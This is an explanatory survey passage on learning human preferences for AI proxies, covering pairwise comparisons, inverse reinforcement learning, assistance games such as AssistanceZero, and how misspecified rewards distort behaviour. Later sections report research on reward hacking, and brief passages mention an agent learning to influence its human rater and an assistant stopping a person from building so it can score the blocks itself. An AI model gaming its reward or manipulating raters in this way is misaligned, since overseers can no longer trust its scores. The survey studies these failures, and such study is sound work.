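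In a team, the same mistake can erase a preference between conventions. Suppose the principal in the two-choice game values "both A" at 12 and "both B" at 10. The proxy's best action is to match its partner's move, so neither outcome has any regret. A principal who judges the proxy by what it could have done, given the partner's move, has no reason to favour one clip over the other. The preference for "both A" appears only if the principal compares each clip with the best result the team could have reached. Instructions to the principal should therefore make clear whether to rate the proxy or the joint outcome.

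People's choices may also fit neither summed reward nor regret. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that training then produces the closest probabilities the Bradley-Terry formula allows, with frequently compared pairs counting more. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average when the choices did not follow the formula, compared with 2.8 when they did.

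They also prove that the formula holds if, in a given situation, the preferred and rejected items are drawn independently. They warn that pairs made by editing one item into the other may violate this condition. A designer would create such a pair by comparing a clip with a corrected version of itself.

The comparisons also have to connect with each other. If a cook only compares onion soups with onion soups and tomato soups with tomato soups, we can't tell from the answers which kind the cook prefers. Pukdee and colleagues found that poorly connected data led to less accurate rewards. Pref-GUIDE may have this weakness, because its five-second windows link early and late behaviour only through a long chain of comparisons.

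Some choices don't fit any set of scores. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, discuss people who prefer whichever option is better on two out of three features. Suppose a household ranks three start times like this:

| Start time | Cost | Quiet | Fairness to the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
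| Afternoon | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Evening | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Morning beats afternoon on cost and quiet, afternoon beats evening on cost and fairness, and evening beats morning on quiet and fairness. A household that always picks the time that wins on more criteria therefore has cyclic preferences. If it compares each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three times the same score and predicts an even split within each pair, even though the household makes the same choice every time. Majority votes can form the same kind of cycle even when every voter is consistent, so combining ratings doesn't avoid the problem.

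Colaço Carr and colleagues drop the scores and look for a policy that no other policy beats on average. In this example, that policy picks each of the three start times with equal probability. That is reasonable given the comparisons, although a household might dislike an unpredictable schedule more than any of the three start times.

### Which partners people prefer

Collecting this feedback is worthwhile only if people want something from a partner that the score leaves out. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, tested this with 501 people in a game called Coins. Each coin matches one of the two players' colours. In the standard version, a player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is their colour.

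People played with four kinds of agent. Two were selfish, and two had a social value orientation of 45 degrees, which means they aimed for equal rewards. One agent in each pair made half its moves at random. People rated the 45-degree agents as much warmer and preferred them. Of the two selfish agents, they preferred the one that made random moves.

People's ratings of an agent's warmth and competence predicted their preferences better than their own scores in the game did. In one of the three experiments, 301 people played a round and then chose whether to play the next one with the same agent or alone. By a standard measure of fit, the score accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in this choice, and the ratings for 24 percent. Each extra unit of perceived warmth roughly doubled the odds of staying with the agent. Perceived competence made no difference to this choice, and in the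 other two experiments people liked agents less the more competent they seemed. This may be partly because a skilful selfish partner takes more of the other player's coins.

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, 287 people caught moving targets together with an AI for a shared score. One agent ignored what the person was doing. Its teams had some of the highest scores, but people chose it over another agent only 20 percent of the time when targets were scarce and 23 percent when they were plentiful. A more considerate agent left alone any target the person was heading for. Its teams scored about as well, and people chose it 65 percent of the time when targets were scarce and 62 percent when they were plentiful.

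The researchers used a Bradley-Terry model to find what explained these choices. Neither player's score had a clear effect. People favoured agents whose scores were close to their own and, when targets were scarce, agents that took fewer of the targets the person was pursuing. A designer could easily write either feature into a reward, but might not think of it before seeing people's choices.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* looked for measures that predict how people will rate an AI partner in Hanabi. Each of 241 people played with two of eight agents and rated their teamwork. Participants earned a dollar for every point of their average score, so they had a reason to value a high-scoring partner. The table shows how closely some of the measures correlated with the ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. One of the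 eight agents played at random, which strongly affects the results.

| Measure | All agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the human | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with copies of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with other kinds of AI agent | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Link between the agent's action and its partner's next one | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Discarding a card it knows is playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

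The score people achieved with an agent accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in ratings, or 4 percent without the random agent. The other measures come from games between AI agents, so a designer could calculate them during training, but none of them predicts the ratings well either. The researchers also report that a 1-point rise in the percentage of moves that discard a playable card is associated with a 9-point fall in the teamwork rating, on a 35-point scale. But apart from the random agent, no agent made this mistake in more than about 0.5 percent of its moves, so the 9-point figure is an extrapolation. The agents also differed in many other ways, so penalising such discards in the reward might not improve the ratings.

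People tend to prefer the higher-scoring partner when the difference is large. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), people averaged 476 points with one partner, and 370 and 356 with the other two, and 48 of 66 ranked the first partner highest.

McKee and colleagues suggest that designers could train agents directly on people's stated preferences. They also warn that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target, and an agent trained this way might learn to influence its rater. Collecting enough answers would also be slow. A round of Coins takes a minute, so a person needs at least two minutes to compare two partners. Bhambri and colleagues allowed their scripted judge 1,400 comparisons in the shared-body tests, which would take a person about 47 hours at that rate.

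## Inferring the reward from demonstrations and shared play

People who don't have time to make hundreds of comparisons still give evidence of their preferences when they do the task themselves. For example, a household that has chosen when to run its washing machine for a year has already shown how it trades convenience against the price of electricity. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) uses recordings of such behaviour to infer a reward that would explain it.

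### One behaviour, many rewards

Suppose each hour of delay saves a household $25 on power, and the household never delays. If it always does what is best for itself, avoiding an hour's delay must be worth at least $25 to it, but the recordings are consistent with any higher value, such as $26 or $400. Another hundred days at the same price would not narrow this range, but a day with a different price might. If the household delays when an hour saves $35, the value must lie between $25 and $35.

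People also make slips, so most IRL methods assume that they choose well but noisily. As in Yu and colleagues' proof about hidden rewards, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the option's value and a larger β means that the person picks the better option more reliably. Suppose the household can either keep its usual time or delay by one hour to save $25, and it keeps its time on nine days out of ten. The two options then differ in value by ln 9/β, or about 2.2/β. If β is 0.44 per dollar, an hour's inconvenience is worth $30. If β is half that, it is worth $35. Choices on days with other prices can distinguish these cases, because a noisy chooser delays half the time when the saving equals the inconvenience.

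This works only if the mistakes are random. A household that has never heard of the cheaper night tariff will keep to its usual time whatever the price, and the method will infer that the household strongly dislikes delay.

### Preferences or mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this problem doesn't go away with more observations. They split a person into a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy π = p(R). For a household that always runs its machine at the usual time, all of these pairs fit:

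| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best start time | Likes the usual time |
| Chooses the worst start time | Dislikes the usual time |
| Chooses the usual time regardless of the reward | Zero for everything |

The pairs predict the same behaviour, but a proxy that maximised the inferred reward would keep the usual time under the first pair, avoid it under the second, and have no reason to prefer any time under the third. The proof assumes the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so a longer recording can't help tell the pairs apart.

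Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, can't reliably separate what a person wants from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding one short step, applying the planner to the reward, turns any such program into a description of the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The pair in the last row needs only the policy and a few more instructions, so it is about as simple as a pair can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward, as in the second row, adds little more than two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

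They also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the empty one, because it has to record how people go wrong. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true pair is very short. But even if the true pair were among the simplest, its opposite would be about as simple.

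The usual reply is to add assumptions about how people err. Some researchers assume that choices are noisy, while others model particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or giving too much weight to the present, and estimate the bias together with the preference. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is the right direction. They point out that people constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree, so they must already share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. An earlier post, *What does an imperfect agent want?* (Armstrong, 2016), favours describing human biases explicitly and telling the program how to correct for them.

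A designer might assume that people respond sensibly to prices they know about, then show the household the night tariff and see whether it starts waiting until night. If it does, ignorance explains the old behaviour better than a dislike of waiting. But the test can mislead if the assumption is wrong, because a household that ignores the tariff out of habit would look like one that dislikes waiting.

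### A cook who passes an onion

It can also be unclear whether a person is acting for herself or for someone else. A cook who passes her partner an onion may want soup, or she may want to help. An observer can't tell which from the handover alone, but the difference affects what a proxy should do in her place. If she wants soup, the proxy should stop passing onions to a partner who wastes them. If she wants to help, it should find out what the partner likes.

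Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate the two motives. They assume that person i, in a group of n, acts on the reward

R_i = r_i + λ_i/(n − 1) × Σ r_k

where r_i is what the person wants for themselves and the sum runs over everyone else in the group. Villin and Dimitrakakis call r_i the "intrinsic reward", but here it means the person's own preferences and not a term that a designer adds, so "own reward" is clearer. The number λ_i is an altruism weight, applied here to the average of the others' rewards. It can also be negative, for someone who benefits from other people's losses.

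Suppose a cook called Ana works with Ben. Passing an onion is worth x to her directly, and it lets Ben earn 8. If her behaviour shows that she values passing at 4 in total, then

x + 8λ = 4

She might get 4 from the soup and not care about Ben, or get nothing from the soup and have λ = 0.5. When she works with Cal, who earns only 2 from an onion, she values passing at 2.5. This gives a second equation, x + 2λ = 2.5, and the only solution to both is x = 2 and λ = 0.25. If Cal had also earned 8, the second equation would have been the same as the first.

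The real problem is harder because the observer doesn't know what Ben and Cal earn. The observer must also infer their rewards from their behaviour, which may itself be partly altruistic. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that even when everyone's λ is known, observing one group leaves each person's own reward uncertain by a potential-based shaping term, which doesn't change the recorded behaviour.

A second group helps because the result of Ana's action depends on what her partner does next, so the kitchen is a different environment for her with Cal than with Ben. If a shaping term's gains and losses cancel when she works with Ben, they usually won't cancel when she works with Cal, and the observer can then rule the term out.

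The theorem requires the two groups to be different enough. Villin and Dimitrakakis express this as a condition on the rank of a matrix that describes how each of Ana's actions leads from one state to the next, with one block for each group. Suppose the observer chooses one potential for the kitchen with Ben and another for the kitchen with Cal. The condition holds if the two potentials can change Ana's reward in exactly the same way only when both are the same constant in every state. It fails if Ben and Cal behave alike.

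If everyone appears in two groups that meet this condition, the recordings determine every λ exactly and every own reward up to a constant. This requires only one more person than the game has players. In a two-player game, for example, three people can form three pairs, with each person in two of them. The theorem assumes that everyone responds to the others with the noisy choice rule, and that the observer knows β and each group's exact policy.

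### Tests of the separation

Villin and Dimitrakakis recommend a probabilistic method because real recordings are finite and the rank condition is hard to check in practice. The method first estimates which policies could have produced each group's recordings, then looks for own rewards and altruism weights that make those policies close to the noisy best response in all the groups at once. It tolerates some departures from the choice rule but still assumes that people mostly do what suits them. Villin and Dimitrakakis say it is unclear whether their measure of these departures captures human irrationality.

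They first tested the method on randomly generated three-player games with 512 states. Four simulated agents could form four different groups of three. The total number of recordings was the same whether they came from one group or all four. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, the error in the altruism weights was 0.024 with four groups and 0.352 with one.

A single group was more informative with a second method, which assumes that the agents follow the noisy choice rule exactly. Its error was 0.059 with one group and 0.040 with four. The assumption held here because the researchers had used the same rule to generate the recordings. The method was less reliable in four-player games, and people are unlikely to follow the rule so closely.

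The second test used a small Overcooked kitchen with three simulated chefs, who worked in pairs. One liked delivering soup, one liked cooking it, and one liked both. All three were selfish or slightly hostile, with λ between −0.25 and 0. The program received 1,000 recordings, either all from one pair or divided among the three possible pairs. The researchers then replaced one chef in a pair with an AI that used the inferred rewards, and set its altruism towards the remaining chef to values from −8 to 8. They measured how much that chef's results differed from those with an AI that knew everyone's true rewards. In the table, MAMQL is an existing method for inferring the rewards of several agents, and imitation copies the recorded behaviour.

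| Method | Error in altruism weights | Error in own rewards | Error in partner's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended method, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Recommended method, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Imitation | – | – | 0.548 |

Even with one pair, the altruism weights were fairly accurate, and the larger errors were in what the chefs wanted for themselves. Those errors are enough to undermine an altruistic AI, because it pursues what it wrongly infers its partner wants. With MAMQL's rewards, raising the AI's altruism didn't help the partner and sometimes made things worse. Imitation was at a disadvantage because it can only repeat the behaviour of unfriendly chefs, while the test covered the whole range of altruism.

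This method could let a principal demonstrate one part of the preference to an AI proxy and state the other. For example, someone who works badly with a colleague could let the proxy learn what they like to do in the kitchen, then ask it to be kinder than they are. So far, the method has worked only with simulated demonstrators who knew one another's own rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis defend that assumption for people who are familiar with each other, but note that strangers would change their behaviour as they learned more about each other. Each simulated agent also had the same λ towards everyone, whereas a person may help a friend and ignore a rival. If so, changing the group also changes λ, and the second equation no longer helps to solve the first.

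### Learning the reward while playing

IRL usually assumes that the demonstrator works alone while the program watches. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that this is a poor way to learn what a person wants. For example, someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows a robot where the spare coffee is. The paper proposes a game in which the person and the robot both act and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Here s is the state, a_H and a_R are the person's and robot's actions, and θ is everything about the reward that only the person knows. Later papers call this an *assistance game*.

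The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ, rather than a finished intrinsic reward, and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. The robot must learn θ to score well, and the person has a reason to reveal θ because doing so makes the robot more helpful.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show why a person may get a better result by teaching the robot than by acting as if alone. In their example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

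Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. If the person acts as if alone, they make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the person instead makes one of each, those two items are worth 1, which is 0.02 less. But the robot then infers that the person values both equally and makes 50 of each, which brings the total to 51, about 4 more than before.

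In the best joint solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 (about 0.45) and 51/92 (about 0.55). A program designed for ordinary expert behaviour would infer from "one of each" that θ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach, even if the program was designed on the assumption that they won't.

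Another test of this used a simulated navigation task, in which a person steers a robot around a grid and the robot later has to find good places by itself. An expert demonstration goes straight to the best place and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. A teaching demonstration also visits other good places. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot did better after teaching demonstrations. Algorithms generated both kinds of demonstration, so the experiment doesn't show that people know how to teach this way.

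### When both sides have to read the signal the same way

A teaching action works only if the robot interprets it as the person intended. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) give an example in which a person can't steer a robot that doesn't expect teaching. The person and the robot are finishing a small structure with one block each. The person wants one of two shapes: both blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top.

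Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot begins with only a 20 percent belief in it. The person puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes the person is acting as if alone reasons that someone who wanted the first shape would always do this, and someone who wanted the second would do it half the time. Its belief in the first shape rises to

(0.2 × 1)/(0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

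This is still below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the second shape. Starting with a block on top wouldn't help, because the first shape has no block there. Whenever the robot's initial belief in the first shape is below one third, the person can't get that shape.

A robot that expects the person to teach it also considers what they could have done instead. Someone who wanted the second shape could have put a block on top, which would have made the goal obvious without giving anything up. Because the person didn't, the robot concludes that they must want the first shape and puts its block at the side, however strongly it had believed otherwise.

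Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning finds the best joint solution whenever each goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. They tested it only on the block example, without human participants. The method also depends on the person thinking the same way. Otherwise, someone who wanted the second shape and happened to start at the side would get the wrong one. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that wrongly assuming that a person is teaching always does worse than wrongly assuming that they aren't.

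Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open how two players arrive at a shared code. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this question in games that repeat over many rounds. In each round, the person sees a preference, which may have changed since the last round, and acts. The assistant sees only the action, responds, and then learns the reward they both received. Even with only ten possible preferences and five actions per player, there are about 30 billion joint policies.

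They designed learning algorithms for both sides that approach at least 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of the reward of the best fixed joint policy. The shortfall from that level per round roughly halves each time the number of rounds grows sixteenfold, or fourfold if the two sides agree beforehand on a mapping from the person's actions to the assistant's policies. They also proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in every game, unless two classes of computational problems that most experts think are different are the same.

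The person's algorithm changes its policy rarely, which gives the assistant time to adapt. Changing policy rarely is useful advice for a human partner, but the guarantee applies only if the person follows the whole algorithm and the assistant receives the true reward after every round. The person would therefore have to supply a score each round.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Early assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces one with more than 10^400. A person and an AI assistant build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions with ten block types. Only the person can see the house plan. Both gain 1 point when either correctly places or removes a block, and both lose 1 point for each mistake.

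The assistant can dig the foundations knowing very little about the house, but it needs much better information before it adds decorations. *MindZero* (2026), which studies a simpler building task, notes that an assistant that waits too long is little help, while one that commits too early may build the wrong thing and have to undo it.

The PPO algorithm failed at this. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best of many variations built 7 percent of the house. That version rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which made the feedback clearer but changed the objective of the game. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

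The AssistanceZero method separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. During training, the program uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves and picks the most promising one. A simulated partner working alone completed 71 percent of the house with 200 building actions. With the trained assistant, the two completed 80 percent, and the partner needed only 158 building actions. The assistant built 27 percent of the house.

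### The human model

Training requires a simulated person, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of one. They had 18 recordings from five people, who built alone in half of them and with an experienced player's help in the other half. The table compares three of the models with the people. The middle column gives each model's error in predicting people's actions when they built alone, so lower is better.

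| Builder | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that maximises the score (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Model that imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Model that combines the two (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 80% | 95% |

The first model builds far better than people do. The second predicts single actions well, but its small errors accumulate and it falls behind. The combined model, piKL, searches for high-scoring moves while staying close to what the imitation model would do. It predicts people's actions almost as well as the imitation model does and builds nearly as fast as people. Assistants trained with piKL partners did best across all the human models, and those trained with score-maximising partners did worst. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, piKL is an assumption about the planner. Laidlaw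 and colleagues could check it against behaviour because they had told the builders what to build.

### Comparison with imitation and with people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared their AssistanceZero assistant with two that learned by imitation. The first predicted what the builder would do next and did it when confident, much as a code-completion tool does. The second started from the first and learned to copy the experienced helper. With the piKL model as partner, these two each built 2 to 3 percent of the house and saved the partner about 5 of its 245 actions. AssistanceZero built 26 percent and saved 66 actions.

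The second imitator had only nine recordings of the helper to copy, while AssistanceZero could practise with a simulated partner indefinitely. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a small amount of human data is more useful for building a human model than for training the assistant directly. It doesn't show how well imitation would work with thousands of recordings.

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. The first build was for practice. In the other four, they worked alone, with the second imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying order. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

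Participants were impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Removing a block was both a step towards the finished house and evidence about the plan, so the person didn't have to rate anything or describe the mistake.

This is the strongest result with real people for any method that infers a reward during play, but the inferred reward was a plan the researchers had supplied. Armstrong objected in a 2016 post that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes people know their own true reward. Participants in this study did know it, because the game gave them access to the plan. The score also counted only correct blocks, so it left out any preference about how to share the work. If a participant had wanted to build the roof herself, the assistant would still have earned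 points for finishing it first.

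## How errors in the specification become errors in behaviour

Several kinds of error can arise between a preference and a learned policy. One is a *missing feature*, such as a builder's wish to do the roof herself, which the score in the Minecraft study left out. The table gives an example of each kind for a household whose machine runs for ten hours a day.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing feature | The form has no field for noise at night |
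| Wrong weight | The household enters $20 for an hour's delay, but would really pay $30 to avoid it |
| Wrong λ | The designer counts all the household's penalties at half their value relative to the power bill |
| Wrong human model | A program infers the $30 figure from past behaviour and assumes the household is more careless than it is |
| Changed preference | The figure was right last year, but someone now works from home |

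### A wrong figure for an hour's delay

Perera and colleagues assume that households enter the right figures, but their prices are enough to work out what a wrong one would do. If both households start at the usual time, each pays $500. If one of them moves by k hours while the other stays, the mover's cost becomes

500 − 25k + ηk

where η is the value it puts on avoiding an hour's delay. At the true η of 30, each hour adds $5, so the proxy should stay. If the household enters 20 by mistake, each hour appears to save $5. The proxy moves by the full ten hours and calculates a cost of $450. The household's real cost is $550, while its neighbour's falls from $500 to $250. The mistake costs the household $50, saves its neighbour $250 and makes the pair better off overall.

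Entering 40 is just as far from the truth, but it doesn't change the schedule, and neither would entering 400. The error matters only if the saving from an hour's delay lies between the true figure and the stated one. A change in prices can therefore make a harmless error costly. If an hour's delay saved $35, a household that had entered 40 would keep its current schedule and miss a gain of $50 over ten hours, while one that had entered 20 would get the right schedule by luck.

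If both households enter 20, the game changes just as it did when λ fell to 20, and each proxy does best to move only if the other stays. The households' entries don't determine whether the proxies alternate or both move on the same day. If they alternate, each household's costs average $400 a day, $100 less than with the correct figures. But if both move on the same day, the machines run together ten hours later, and each household pays $500 for power and bears $300 of inconvenience.

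### Errors when neighbours take turns

Overstating η is harmless in a single round at these prices, but can be harmful when the same households meet every day. Moving first is worthwhile only if p, the extra inconvenience divided by the $250 congestion cost, is less than the discount factor δ.

Suppose δ is 0.6 and the true p is 0.5, which corresponds to $37.50 for an hour's delay, but the household enters $42.50, which makes p 0.7. If both households always keep their usual time, each household's long-run cost is 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.50 units. With the true p, moving first and then alternating would cost 1.5/(1 − 0.36), or 2.34. The proxy instead calculates 1.7/(1 − 0.36), or 2.66, so it turns down an arrangement that would have helped its principal.

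The neighbour loses more than the household. If the neighbour's p is also 0.5, it would have lost 1.41 units by taking turns and now loses 2.50. The household's error adds 0.16 units to its own loss and 1.09 to the neighbour's, about seven times as much. Neither is likely to notice, because their bills look the same as always. An error's size is a poor guide to the harm it does, because the harm depends on which threshold the error crosses. Much of that harm may fall on someone who had no part in the specification.

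### A missing feature and a wrong λ

A household can enter every figure correctly and still get the wrong schedule. Suppose it correctly enters the cost of each hour's delay as $20, but it also minds noise after 10 p.m. at $15 an hour and has nowhere to enter that. The machine normally runs from 6 a.m. to 4 p.m., so it can start up to six hours late and still finish by 10 p.m. Each of those six hours saves $25 and costs $20, while each further hour saves $25 and costs $35. The best schedule is therefore a six-hour delay, at a total cost of $470. The proxy doesn't count the noise, so it chooses a ten-hour delay, which costs the household $510, compared with $500 for no delay at all.

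A wrong λ keeps the household's preferences in proportion to each other but gives them all too much or too little weight against the power bill. If delay costs $30 an hour and noise $15, the penalty for the ten-hour delay is $360, more than the $250 it saves. Halving λ reduces the penalty to $180, so the proxy chooses the delay. The proxy still chooses correctly between schedules with the same power bill, so a designer who tests only such choices will miss the error.

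### A wrong model of the person

When a program infers the cost of delay from behaviour, a wrong assumption about how reliably the household chooses can distort the estimate. Suppose the household delays its machine on nine days out of ten when an hour's delay saves $35. Under the noisy choice rule, delaying must be worth ln 9/β dollars more than not delaying, where β measures how reliably the household picks the better option. If β is 0.44 per dollar, the advantage is $5, so an hour's delay costs the household $30. A program that assumes a more careless household, with β at 0.2, infers an advantage of $11 and a cost of $24. This estimate is just below the $25 threshold at ordinary prices, so the proxy will move the machine by ten hours every day.

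If the recordings come instead from days when an hour saves $25, and the household keeps its usual time on nine of every ten of those days, the same assumption makes the estimate too high, but the schedule stays the same. With recordings from both kinds of day, the estimate is halfway between $25 and $35 for any value of β, so varied prices protect against a wrong β.

### A preference that has changed

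A household whose figure rises from $20 to $30 can enter the new number if the proxy reads that number each time it makes a schedule. But if the designer trained the proxy with the old figure built in, the proxy needs more training.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) studies a similar choice for programs that make predictions. Suppose someone must decide whether to act on a warning, where a false alarm costs $1 and a missed danger costs $4. If the program accurately estimates the probability of danger, the person should act when that probability is at least 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. If the cost of a missed danger later falls to $1, the threshold rises to 50 percent, but the program doesn't need to change. A program trained with the original costs, however, may have learned to treat some different cases alike, and no later adjustment can separate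 them.

Gans proves that, under certain conditions, leaving preferences out of training is at least as good as building them in for any decision of this kind. One condition is that building them in makes learning finer distinctions less worthwhile for the program. Another is that users apply the right threshold themselves. If that is too difficult for them, building in the preferences can be better.

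The proof concerns a single decision-maker whose choice doesn't affect what the program is predicting, whereas a household's choice affects its neighbour. If the neighbour's proxy has adapted to the old schedule, a new figure may cause both machines to run at the same time until the two proxies adjust.

### When a higher score means a worse result

An agent engages in *reward hacking* when it scores well on the reward it was given but does badly by the reward its designer wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a test for whether this is possible. Two reward functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

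J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals under the two rewards. In other words, some change of policy looks like an improvement under one reward and a step backwards under the other.

In the household example, suppose the neighbour always keeps its usual time. Each hour of delay then actually costs the household a net $5. If the stated figure is 40, each hour appears to cost $15, so the stated reward ranks all schedules in the same order as the true reward. If the stated figure is 20, the order is reversed, and every improvement in the proxy's score makes the household worse off.

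Leaving out part of a reward is sometimes safe. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the stated reward covers only the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's preference between two sets of rooms. If it covers only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer to have those two cleaned.

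Even the first of these rewards becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic one day in ten and otherwise does nothing averages 0.1 points under the stated reward, while one that cleans the kitchen every day averages 0, even though the owner would much prefer the clean kitchen.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If the agent can use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are safe from hacking only if they rank all policies alike or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The same holds if the agent is limited to policies that score close to the maximum. If the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, however, some reward that differs from the true one is always safe from hacking.

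The theorem shows that a bad change of policy exists, but an agent may never make it. In the example of the robot with the kitchen habit, a robot trained on the stated reward would normally learn to clean both the attic and the bedroom, which is worth 2 points to the owner. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their definition may be too strict. They also consider a single agent in a finite environment, so the result applies to a shared task only while the partner's policy stays fixed.

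*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to what designers worry about. It starts from a reference policy, such as the way people already behave, under which the stated reward must correlate with the true one. Hacking occurs if the best policy for the stated reward earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and notes that it is less strict than the earlier one.

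The household that minds noise shows how a reward can pass the first part and fail the second. Suppose the household has always delayed its machine by between zero and six hours, choosing each delay equally often. Over that range the stated and true costs are identical, so a designer who checked the reward against the household's records would find a perfect match. The proxy then chooses a ten-hour delay, which nobody had tried, and the household's cost rises from an average of $485 to $510.

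### How far a missing feature can lead

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how bad the result can get when a reward leaves out something the designer values. In its example, a website ranks content by four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of its community. The designer values their sum, but limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at 100 or less. The best ranking scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. A program that maximises only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 and lets the others fall to 0, for a total of about 14.1. In the paper's simulation, the total first rises, then levels off and falls.

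They prove that under four conditions the loss has no limit, whichever features the designer includes. First, the program must keep improving the stated reward until it approaches the maximum. Second, resources must be limited, so that improving one feature eventually makes another worse. Third, pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad for the person, as happens when each further gain is worth less or takes more resources. Fourth, at least one feature outside the reward must be able to fall very low.

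The last condition doesn't hold for the household, because the earliest and latest start times limit how far the proxy can go. These limits can even make up for a missing feature. With a latest start of noon, the machine always finishes by 10 p.m., so the lack of a field for noise does no harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies, one of which is to have the program leave everything outside its reward unchanged. Any gain in the score is then a real gain, provided the stated reward is correct when those things stay fixed. But the program needs a way to identify what it should leave alone, which is difficult when nobody has listed it.

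The other remedy is for the person to update the reward regularly so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. This works only if the program changes the world slowly compared with the person's updates and damages a feature missing from the reward only when it gains something in return. Without the second condition, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch the program off immediately. In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, but the person has to know at every step which features matter most and which matter least.

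### A bonus for handing things over

In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) tested a reward that looks sensible but fails, using teams of three AI cooks in Overcooked. In a kitchen called Pipeline, the cooks do well if they pass ingredients along a line, but teams trained with MAPPO, a standard method, scored 68 percent lower than a simple hand-written passing strategy. To encourage passing, the researchers added a bonus each time one cook put down an item and another picked it up shortly afterwards. They trained each version 12 times. The table shows average scores ± the standard deviation between runs.

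| Kitchen | No bonus | Handoff bonus | Influence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 105.1 ± 16.8 | 48.0 ± 47.7 | 155.5 ± 48.4 |
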